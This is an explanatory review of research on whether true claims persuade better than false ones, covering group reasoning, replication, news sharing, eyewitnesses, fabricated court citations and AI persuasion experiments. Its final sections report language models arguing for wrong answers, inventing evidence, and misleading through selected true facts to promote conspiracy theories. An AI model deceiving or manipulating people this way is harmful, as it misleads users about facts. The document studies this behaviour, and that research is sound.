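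On the nine shared problems, a rationale's length predicted the accuracy of its answer nearly as well as the novices' preferences did. Length had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.34 for the novices' preferences and 0.41 for the experts'. The preference for longer explanations would therefore have served readers fairly well here. But the teams were all trying to find the right answer, and none had reason to pad a bad argument. The 62% doesn't measure how well readers would do against a skilled speaker defending a false answer, which later experiments with AI persuaders test.

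### One argument against a wrong answer

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students three similar problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. After the students answered, they each read an argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students with a right answer who read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

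Their next experiments used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. In one version, participants read an argument for each answer, and 21 of the 50 who had started with "cannot be determined" changed to "yes".

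The wording of the argument might have persuaded them. Trouche and colleagues therefore changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which can't be determined, and showed people the same two arguments. This time only 1 of the 26 who had started with "cannot be determined" changed to "yes". The argument for "yes" persuaded 42% of people when it was valid and 4% when it wasn't, a truth advantage of about 38 points among people who began by disagreeing with it. This is a good test because the text and the starting answer were the same in both cases. Even so, more than half of the people who read the valid two-line proof were not convinced by it.

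### Truth wins

People do better still when they can argue back. The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and a person must choose which to turn over to check the rule that every card with an A has a 4 on the back. The correct choices are the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.

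*Due deference to denialism* (Levy, 2017) reports that success rises from around 10% to 70% when people can discuss the task in groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists other studies that found smaller rises, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

These figures are remarkable because most members of a typical group start with a wrong answer. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the task alone, a majority of a five-person group will be right less than 1% of the time. If one member with the right answer always convinces the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", the group will be right 41% of the time. That is still well below 70%, so some groups probably reached an answer that no member had at the start. But if individuals succeed 20% of the time, truth wins alone gives 67%.

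Trouche and colleagues also had students discuss the puzzle about Paul and Linda in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where somebody had solved it alone, every member came to accept the answer, even though in five groups one person had to convince others who all agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers left out another group that had a member with the right answer but rejected it, arguing that some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried.

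In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Few people expect discussion to help this much. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. According to Levy, psychologists who study reasoning knew how badly individuals do, but they also underestimated how well groups do.

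### Being right and sounding sure

People who are right may persuade others by sounding more confident. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 pairs did so when it was wrong. Another study found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were unsure of it.

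Trouche and colleagues reply that someone who picked the right answer by luck has no good argument for it. In their experiments with the puzzle about Paul and Linda, they counted an answer as right only if the person could also justify it. In 4 of the 11 groups where the right answer prevailed, the most confident member had been wrong. So their result shows that people who understand a problem can convince others who are more confident, but not that everyone with a true belief can.

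Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, measured correctness and confidence separately in ordinary teaching. In six university classes, 208 students answered multiple-choice questions, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, discussed each question with a neighbour and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. When partners disagreed, students who were initially wrong switched to the right answer 42% of the time, while those who were initially right switched to a wrong one 21% of the time.

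Students were more likely to keep their answers if they were confident and their partners weren't. Each extra point of a student's own confidence multiplied the odds of keeping the answer by 1.25. But being right multiplied those odds by 4.48 even when both partners' confidence was the same, as much as nearly seven extra points of confidence would. An alternative explanation is reputation, since students chose their own neighbours, who may have known which of them was usually right.

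If the students had always followed the more confident partner, they would have reached 69%. If every pair with at least one correct partner had chosen the correct answer, they would have reached 80%. Discussion therefore produced about half of the possible improvement.

### Demonstrability

A group settles on the right answer when a member who has it can show the others that it is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues call this property of a problem its *demonstrability*. The group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, in which one answer is correct. The member with that answer needs enough ability, motivation and time to explain it, and the others need to know the system well enough to follow.

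Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, describe demonstrability as a matter of degree, with mathematics at one end and matters of taste at the other. Many questions lie in between. For example, knowing the distance from New York to Chicago doesn't tell a group the distance from New York to Cleveland, but it lets them correct some bad guesses. People seem to understand this to some extent. Adults and children aged nine or ten preferred group discussion for a Sudoku puzzle, but separate answers for which fruit is the most popular in the world.

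*Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* reports an experiment that combined people's votes without letting them talk. On syllogisms where belief and logic conflicted, larger groups did worse because most individuals were wrong. Discussion could in principle correct such a group if one member could prove the answer. But on general knowledge questions, where people can rarely prove anything to each other, groups tend to choose the popular answer whether or not it is right.

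Even on logic problems, a group doesn't always adopt the right answer when one of its members has it. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) had 24 groups of Argentine students judge whether syllogisms were valid. They conclude that the best description of the groups is "truth wins", the rule that a group will be right if at least one member is, because it correctly predicted 79% of the groups' answers. But nearly every group had at least one member who was right about any given syllogism, so the rule almost always predicted a right answer, and the groups were right 78% of the time. When only one member had started with the right answer, the group ended up right just 27% of the time. Many of those lone members had probably guessed, since the only choices were "valid" and "invalid".

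Discussion also made those students more inclined to accept arguments, whether valid or invalid. On average, individuals accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 31% of the invalid ones, while groups accepted 93% and 37%. By a rough calculation, *d′* was 1.1 for individuals and 1.8 for groups, so the groups were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But *c* fell from about zero to −0.6, which indicates a stronger bias toward accepting arguments. For invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the groups were, if anything, slightly less accurate than individuals.

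In a second study, Massolo and Traversi used syllogisms about abortion and found that groups were better described as following the majority than as adopting the right answer whenever one member had it. They suggest the students argued for their side instead of the right answer. That is plausible, but a member who alone had the right answer won the group over in 7 of 17 cases, no worse than on the factual syllogisms.

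### Discussing the news

News stories are less like mathematics, since readers usually can't prove them true or false on the spot. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, had 111 students rate two real and two fake stories, then either discuss each one in a group of three or write about it alone. For fake stories discussed in groups, accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 on a scale of 1 to 6. The rise for fake stories that students wrote about alone was smaller and could easily have been chance. Accuracy on the real stories did not improve.

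The students may have become more sceptical rather than more discerning. Across both tasks, their belief in the fake stories fell by 0.36 points and in the real ones by 0.15, although the second change was not statistically reliable. Accuracy across all four stories didn't reliably improve.

The effect of partners suggests the same thing. Of 45 students whose partners had judged a fake story more accurately than they had, 30 improved after discussing it. Of 44 whose partners had judged it less accurately, only 16 got worse. Carbone and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that good arguments prevailed over social pressure. But among the 22 students whose partners had been equally accurate, 15 also improved and only one got worse. Talking about a fake story apparently made most people doubt it, whatever their partners thought. Carbone and colleagues note that even a weak argument can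 raise doubts about a story, while only facts can establish that it is true. The study was small and exploratory and used only four stories, so its results are not conclusive.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, both to find reasons that will convince others and to evaluate the reasons others give. Their argumentative theory would explain why people reason poorly alone and well together. People search for reasons lazily and in favour of their own side, but they are more demanding and objective when they judge somebody else's. Mercier predicts that reasoning works better the more debate and disagreement there is, because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments.

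The experiments on groups fit this prediction, but they can't show what reasoning evolved for. Groups can also pool their knowledge and share the work, which would help them whatever the origin of reasoning. Taber and Lodge's experiments on gun control also give reason to doubt that people judge others' arguments objectively when they care about the conclusion. People who already agree may become more extreme when they talk to each other, although Levy argues that enough variety of opinion can prevent this.

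When ProSocial World (2018) asked Mercier and Sperber about the common view that other people are gullible, they pointed to small groups, where whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the others. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) goes further and argues that people are generally too hard to persuade. Part of his case is that people must have evolved some ability to sort good information from bad, because they would have stopped listening to others if it had regularly misled them.

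That argument supports the existence of an ability that works on average, in the conditions where it evolved. People could still make large errors on subjects where they can't check what they hear, such as Velikovsky's history of the ancient world. The evidence from small groups has the same limit, because it comes mostly from puzzles whose answers one person can prove to another. The illusory truth effect also poses a problem for Mercier, since people believe a claim more when a single source repeats it.

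People who are hard to persuade can still be misled. Levy discusses Americans who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. Among conservatives, those with better reasoning skills and more scientific knowledge reject it more often. Levy thinks this happens because people decide whom to trust by looking for signs of competence and goodwill. Once a subject becomes political, a scientist who states the consensus can seem to belong to the other side, so listeners discount what she says. Their caution leads them away from the truth. Mercier could accept the example, since he thinks people trust too little more often than too much. But it still shows that people's general resistance to persuasion is a poor guide to how well they tell true claims from false ones.

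### What persuasion research means by a strong argument

An older body of research seems to show that people who think carefully follow good arguments. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people with the motivation and ability to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments, while others rely more on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise. In a 1981 experiment, students listened to a recorded proposal for a new examination at their university. Those who expected to have to take it were influenced more by the strength of the arguments, while the others were influenced more by the source's expertise.

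But Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on readers who were told to think about them. An argument counted as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones. Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected in 1995 that this makes the result partly circular. People who think carefully find the strong arguments more persuasive because the researchers selected arguments that such people like. If a fallacy impressed the test readers, it would count as a strong argument, and the researchers would then record a careful listener's mistake as a response to quality.

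The model still makes a claim that could have been false, which is that people who don't care about the outcome distinguish less between the two sets of arguments. It can't show that people who do care get closer to the truth, because the proposal about the examination has no known right answer. Marcoci and colleagues avoided the circularity by scoring the teams' answers separately from readers' opinions of the rationales.

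### How convincing writers expect to be

*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) presents the DeFaBel corpus, a collection of 1,031 short German texts whose writers had to convince a reader of a given statement whether or not they believed it. Some statements were true and others false, such as the claim that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. Writers rated how persuasive their own text was from 1 to 5. The average was 2.99 for true statements and 3.14 for false ones, although Aristotle's claim that the truth is easier to prove suggests that writers should feel more confident when they argue for it.

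The difference is small, and Velutharambath and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. Belief made more difference: confidence averaged 3.34 when writers believed the statement and 2.91 when they didn't. But belief can't explain why confidence was lower for true statements, because writers believed the statement in 45% of the texts for true ones and 33% of those for false ones. Among writers who didn't believe what they were arguing, the gap was wider, with averages of 2.73 for true statements and 3.02 for false ones.

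The choice of statements may explain this result. Velutharambath and colleagues started from a set of questions that people often answer wrongly and kept those that divided opinion most. People usually know a familiar story about why a popular misconception is true, but they may find a surprising fact hard to defend without specialist knowledge. The researchers also never used a true and a false version of the same statement, so the false ones may have been on easier topics. No readers rated the texts, so nobody knows whether the writers were right about which texts would convince people.

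## Records from science, news, courts and forecasting

Outside the laboratory, speakers aren't randomly assigned to sides, but researchers can still collect claims that people have already accepted, repeated or acted on, and find out later which were true. These records come from real audiences, often with a lot at stake. But someone has chosen which claims to check, and many records measure attention, such as citations or shares, rather than belief.

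### Findings that failed to replicate

Scientists replicate an experiment by running it again to see whether they get the same result. Three large projects replicated experiments from leading journals. The original result reappeared in 39% of the psychology experiments, 61% of 18 economics experiments and 62% of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, counted the citations that 80 of these papers had received by the end of 2019. Those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. This is a large gap, since a typical paper in the psychology journals involved gets 3 to 6 citations a year. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* misreported this difference as a ratio, saying that the failed papers attracted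 citations "over 150 times more often".

Before the replications, researchers bet on which findings would replicate, and their bets predicted the outcomes well. The papers they expected to fail had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting results, but could not test this.

If they are right, the gap needn't mean that weak findings are more convincing. Suppose half of all submitted results are interesting, half are solid, and neither quality makes the other more likely. If journals reject only results that are neither interesting nor solid, every unsound result they print will be interesting, but only half of the solid ones will be. The unsound papers will then collect more citations on average, even though interesting submissions were as likely as dull ones to be solid.

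The gap is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at the psychology project alone, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations in psychology do not predict replicability in either direction. In systems biology, which builds computer models of living things, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 averaged 3.4 more citations than those that could not be reproduced. Reproducing a model means getting the same output from it again, which is an easier test than repeating an experiment on people. These studies suggest that a paper's popularity is a poor guide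 to whether its finding will hold up, but they don't establish that popular papers are generally less likely to hold up.

A failed replication seems to reduce a paper's influence only slowly. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that just 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared citations of 228 papers that failed to replicate with each paper's own earlier trend. This avoids a comparison with successful papers, which may differ in other ways. They estimated that citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, a drop of 14%, and that the decline grew with time. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused part of the decline.

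### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, traced about 126,000 chains of posts on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, each made up of one user's post and its retweets. Six fact-checking organizations had investigated the stories and agreed on at least 95% of their verdicts. Users were 70% more likely to pass on a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Neither follower counts nor automated accounts explain the difference, because the accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers and automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally.

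Fact-checkers' choices about which stories to check could produce a difference like this by themselves. Suppose 1,000 true and 1,000 false stories are circulating, and 100 of each become popular. Fact-checkers investigate all the popular false stories but only 30 of the popular true ones, because nobody doubts the rest. They also investigate 90 of the 900 unpopular stories of each kind. Among the stories they check, 53% of the false ones became popular (100 of 190) but only 25% of the true ones (30 of 120), although the real rate is 10% for both.

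Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether relying on fact-checkers had skewed their results by having three students investigate 13,240 further chains that no fact-checker had examined. The results were nearly identical, which is a good answer to that worry. But the stories came from a program designed to detect rumours, so the second sample also left out most ordinary news that nobody disputes. The study therefore compares false rumours only with true rumours, and they may do much worse against routine reporting. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the Facebook study was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013.

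False stories had also seemed to spread in a distinctive pattern, through longer chains of people. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and compared true and false chains of the same size, the difference almost disappeared. False stories apparently spread in the same pattern as true ones, but reached more people because each person who saw them was more likely to pass them on.

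Novelty may be the reason people shared the false stories more. Vosoughi and colleagues compared true and false stories with a sample of what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false stories differed more from that sample than the true ones did. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty caused the sharing, but that explanation would make sense, since someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as they like.

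This need not conflict with laboratory findings that familiar claims seem truer than new ones, because people can share a story without believing it. In an experiment that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2021, participants called true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only about 6 points more willing to share them. The Twitter data therefore show what people think is worth sharing, but are weak evidence about what they believe. They are even weaker evidence about arguments, since many of the posts contained none.

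### Experts whom the media consult

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of various future events. He collected about 82,000 estimates and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain did not happen. Their confidence was therefore informative, like that of the students who judged syllogisms in the laboratory, but a listener should have discounted it heavily.

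Tetlock compared "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, with "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more easily. The hedgehogs were more confident but less accurate, particularly when making long-range forecasts in their own field. Experts whom journalists often consulted tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to the fact that a bold, simple story makes better television than a list of qualifications.

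The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had picked hard questions, on which specialists disagree. Experts may do far better on the many questions they consider settled, so their record in Tetlock's study is no reason to ignore them on those. The finding about fame has a separate weakness, which is that Tetlock collected the forecasts in private and did not measure whether viewers believed what the experts said in public. Prominence reflects whom producers and editors want to hear from, and they may invite someone because he is entertaining.

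In experiments, a confident witness loses more credibility for an error than a hesitant one does. Commentators can often avoid this penalty because they seldom give a date or a probability in public, so nobody can say for certain that they were wrong. When their forecasts failed, the experts Tetlock studied often said they had been nearly right or that the event would still happen.

### Confident witnesses

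Juries have to decide whether to believe a witness, and DNA tests have sometimes shown much later that the witness was wrong. In *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett examines the cases of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction. He reports that eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 190 of them, and that almost all of these witnesses were certain by the time of the trial.

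Exonerations can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong. If 1,000 confident witnesses testify and 950 are right, only the other 50 can ever appear among the exonerations. Garrett also found that in 92 of the 161 trials whose records he could examine, the witness had been unsure when first identifying the defendant. These witnesses became certain later, after seeing the defendant again and perhaps hearing from the police that they had chosen the right man.

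Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, conclude that an eyewitness's confidence and accuracy are strongly related if police run the first lineup properly. The lineup should contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer running it shouldn't know who the suspect is, and should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. As soon as the witness identifies someone, the officer should record how sure the witness is. If police break these rules, Wixted and Wells think that even a very confident identification can be unreliable.

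Others think this is too pessimistic about ordinary police work. *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a reply by Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund. They used Wixted and Wells's own analyses to argue that a witness's confidence can indicate accuracy even when the lineup is flawed. They suggest that a jury may learn more from that confidence than from knowing whether police followed every rule.

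KPBS reports some evidence from a study of real investigations that witnesses' first identifications are more accurate when they are more confident. The study covered 348 photo lineups that Houston police held in 2013. The researchers did not know for certain who was guilty, so they estimated accuracy from how often witnesses picked people whom police knew to be innocent.

Even a confident first identification can be wrong. Suppose such identifications are 95% likely to be right when half of all suspects in lineups are guilty, a likelihood ratio of 19. If police put people in lineups on weaker suspicion, so that only one suspect in five is guilty, the same identification is about 83% likely to be right. A juror who hears only how sure the witness is can't adjust for how likely the suspect was to be guilty before the lineup.

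### Court cases that never existed

Since 2023, judges have also received many filings that cite court decisions invented by language models, which lawyers call "hallucinations". Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

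A federal court in California appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, to settle a dispute over documents in *Lacey v. State Farm*. In his 2025 order, he wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities cited in a brief, then looked them up and found that they didn't exist. About 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to write an outline, a second firm had based the brief on it, and nobody had checked the research. When Wilner asked about two of the citations, the lawyers removed those and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other errors still in it.

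Wilner caught the errors before he ruled, but other decision-makers have not. Charlotin lists a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. He also lists a Georgia case in which the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, and he attributes invented citations in that case to both the prosecutor and the judge. These cases show that invented authorities can get into rulings, but the rulings might have gone the same way without them.

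Readers trusted the citations partly because of their form. One citation in the *Lacey* brief, *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, 164 Cal.App.3d 476, 489 (1985), gives a volume, a series of reports, page numbers and a year. Before language models, someone who supplied these details had almost always looked up a case, since inventing one took deliberate fraud that any opponent could expose. The format was therefore good evidence that the case existed. A language model can produce the same format whether or not the case exists, so the format's likelihood ratio falls towards 1 in text that nobody has checked.

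*National Steel Products* is a real case, but the long quotation from it, which seemed to support the lawyers' position strongly, was invented. A model can write a passage to fit an argument exactly, while a lawyer who searches real judgments is limited to what the judges wrote. A reader who judges authorities by how well they fit the argument may therefore prefer the invented ones. Irrelevant neuroscience had a similar effect on people who rated explanations in the laboratory.

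Checking a text with more AI doesn't necessarily help. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), tests published in 2025 found invented or mistaken material in 17% to 33% of answers from specialized research tools, even though these tools look up legal documents before they answer.

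A conclusion can be true even if a citation for it is invented. Wilner noted that the *Lacey* brief's account of the law was not far wrong, though he didn't accept this as an excuse. So these filings show that readers can overestimate the support for a claim that may still be true.

The database also doesn't show how often AI tools make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with them. The rise in cases may reflect wider use, better detection, or both. Lee (2026) warns that his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* includes suspected and disputed incidents. He classifies 64% of its entries as involving people or companies without lawyers, but says this doesn't show that they make such errors more often than lawyers do.

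The errors courts record are probably the easiest to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can check in seconds whether a case exists, but they have to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to, or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. Every case in such a brief can be real, and it may take a lawyer who knows the dispute to see that the argument is bad.

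## Experiments in which AI systems argue for true and false claims

A language model will usually argue for whichever answer an experimenter gives it, and can do so thousands of times. Researchers can therefore randomly assign it a true or false answer to defend, and measure directly how much arguing for the truth helps it convince. Court records don't allow this comparison, because a lawyer doesn't argue both sides of a case.

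### A language model against paid human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and future events, with two possible answers to each question. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for.

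Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its lead was 3.5 points when it argued for a right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for a wrong one.

The truth advantage depends on the percentage of questions, *p*, that people get right without help. When Claude argues for the right answer, the share of people choosing it rises by 88.6 − *p* points. When Claude argues for the wrong answer, the share choosing that answer rises by 45.7 − (100 − *p*) points. The truth advantage is the difference between these gains, 142.9 − 2*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 71. For human persuaders, it is 149.8 − 2*p*, so their truth advantage was about 7 points larger than Claude's whatever *p* is.

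By the same figures, participants answered about 71% of the questions correctly after talking to Claude and 75% after talking to a person. Claude persuaded its listeners more often but left them less accurate, because it was especially good at defending wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders did. Its influence faded over the ten questions, while theirs did not.

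### Many claims, accurate or not

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

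Several suspected sources of persuasive power had little effect. Using ten times as much computation in a model's original training added about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model information about the listener's views and background added about 0.4 points.

Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, raising its persuasiveness by up to 51%. The more successful method used a second program that learned from past conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies and the program picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model.

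The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions, including ones that told the model to use stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to provide facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

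Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The premises got worse as the arguments became more convincing, but this doesn't measure the truth advantage, since political positions usually have no known right answer. Perhaps a model that has to make 25 claims instead of 10 runs out of well-established ones. Or perhaps false claims persuade better because the model can invent them to fit the argument, like the made-up quotation in the *Lacey* brief.

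Later experiments give little support to the idea that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. AI moved listeners 8.2 points further than randomly recruited people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours researching issues they had chosen.

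Forty-three of these debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' usual message length and writing speed, the gap disappeared (0.0 points, give or take 1.7). Without those limits, the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters had originally taken about 95 seconds to write 54.

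The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners seem not to have noticed when claims were inaccurate, as the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with the feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up.

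The experiment can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded listeners, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the messages. A listener who gets 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation has about 23 seconds for each, including reading and replying, so she may have no time to think of objections. Confident language is a less likely explanation here than in the quiz, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human speakers did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead.

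Giving weight to the number of reasons offered for a claim is often sensible, but not when the speaker can produce as many as it likes for any conclusion.

AI also changed what people did. In another of these experiments, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. But the effects on political attitudes mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human speakers' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

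### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the model argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the true position.

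The first study used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The truth advantage, which is the fall minus the rise, was therefore −1.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. The second study used the ordinary version, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, an advantage of +1.0 that could also be due to chance.

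In both studies, participants thought better of the model that misled them. In the first, they gave its arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They also said it told them more that they hadn't heard before, and found it more collaborative. That may be because they had picked theories they half believed, so the truthful model had to contradict them. (An analysis that pools all four studies reports higher ratings for the truthful model, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the conflict.)

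Before participants left, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that people can abandon a belief that an AI has just given them. But people outside an experiment can rarely expect a correction that comes immediately and begins with an admission that they were misled.

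In the third study, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points, much less than before. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, which was not reliably less than before. More accurate arguments are therefore not always less persuasive.

In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for some of the reduction. In the others, belief still rose by about 8 points, although only 6% of the claims the model made for conspiracy theories were clearly false. Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer selling his box, the model persuaded people by choosing which true things to mention. Costello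 and colleagues call this "paltering" and point out that a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time won't catch it.

The fourth study allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the claims made for the theories, 41% of Claude's, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's were false. Gemini had the highest share of false claims and was the least persuasive of the three models that promoted the theories, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

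### Whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser

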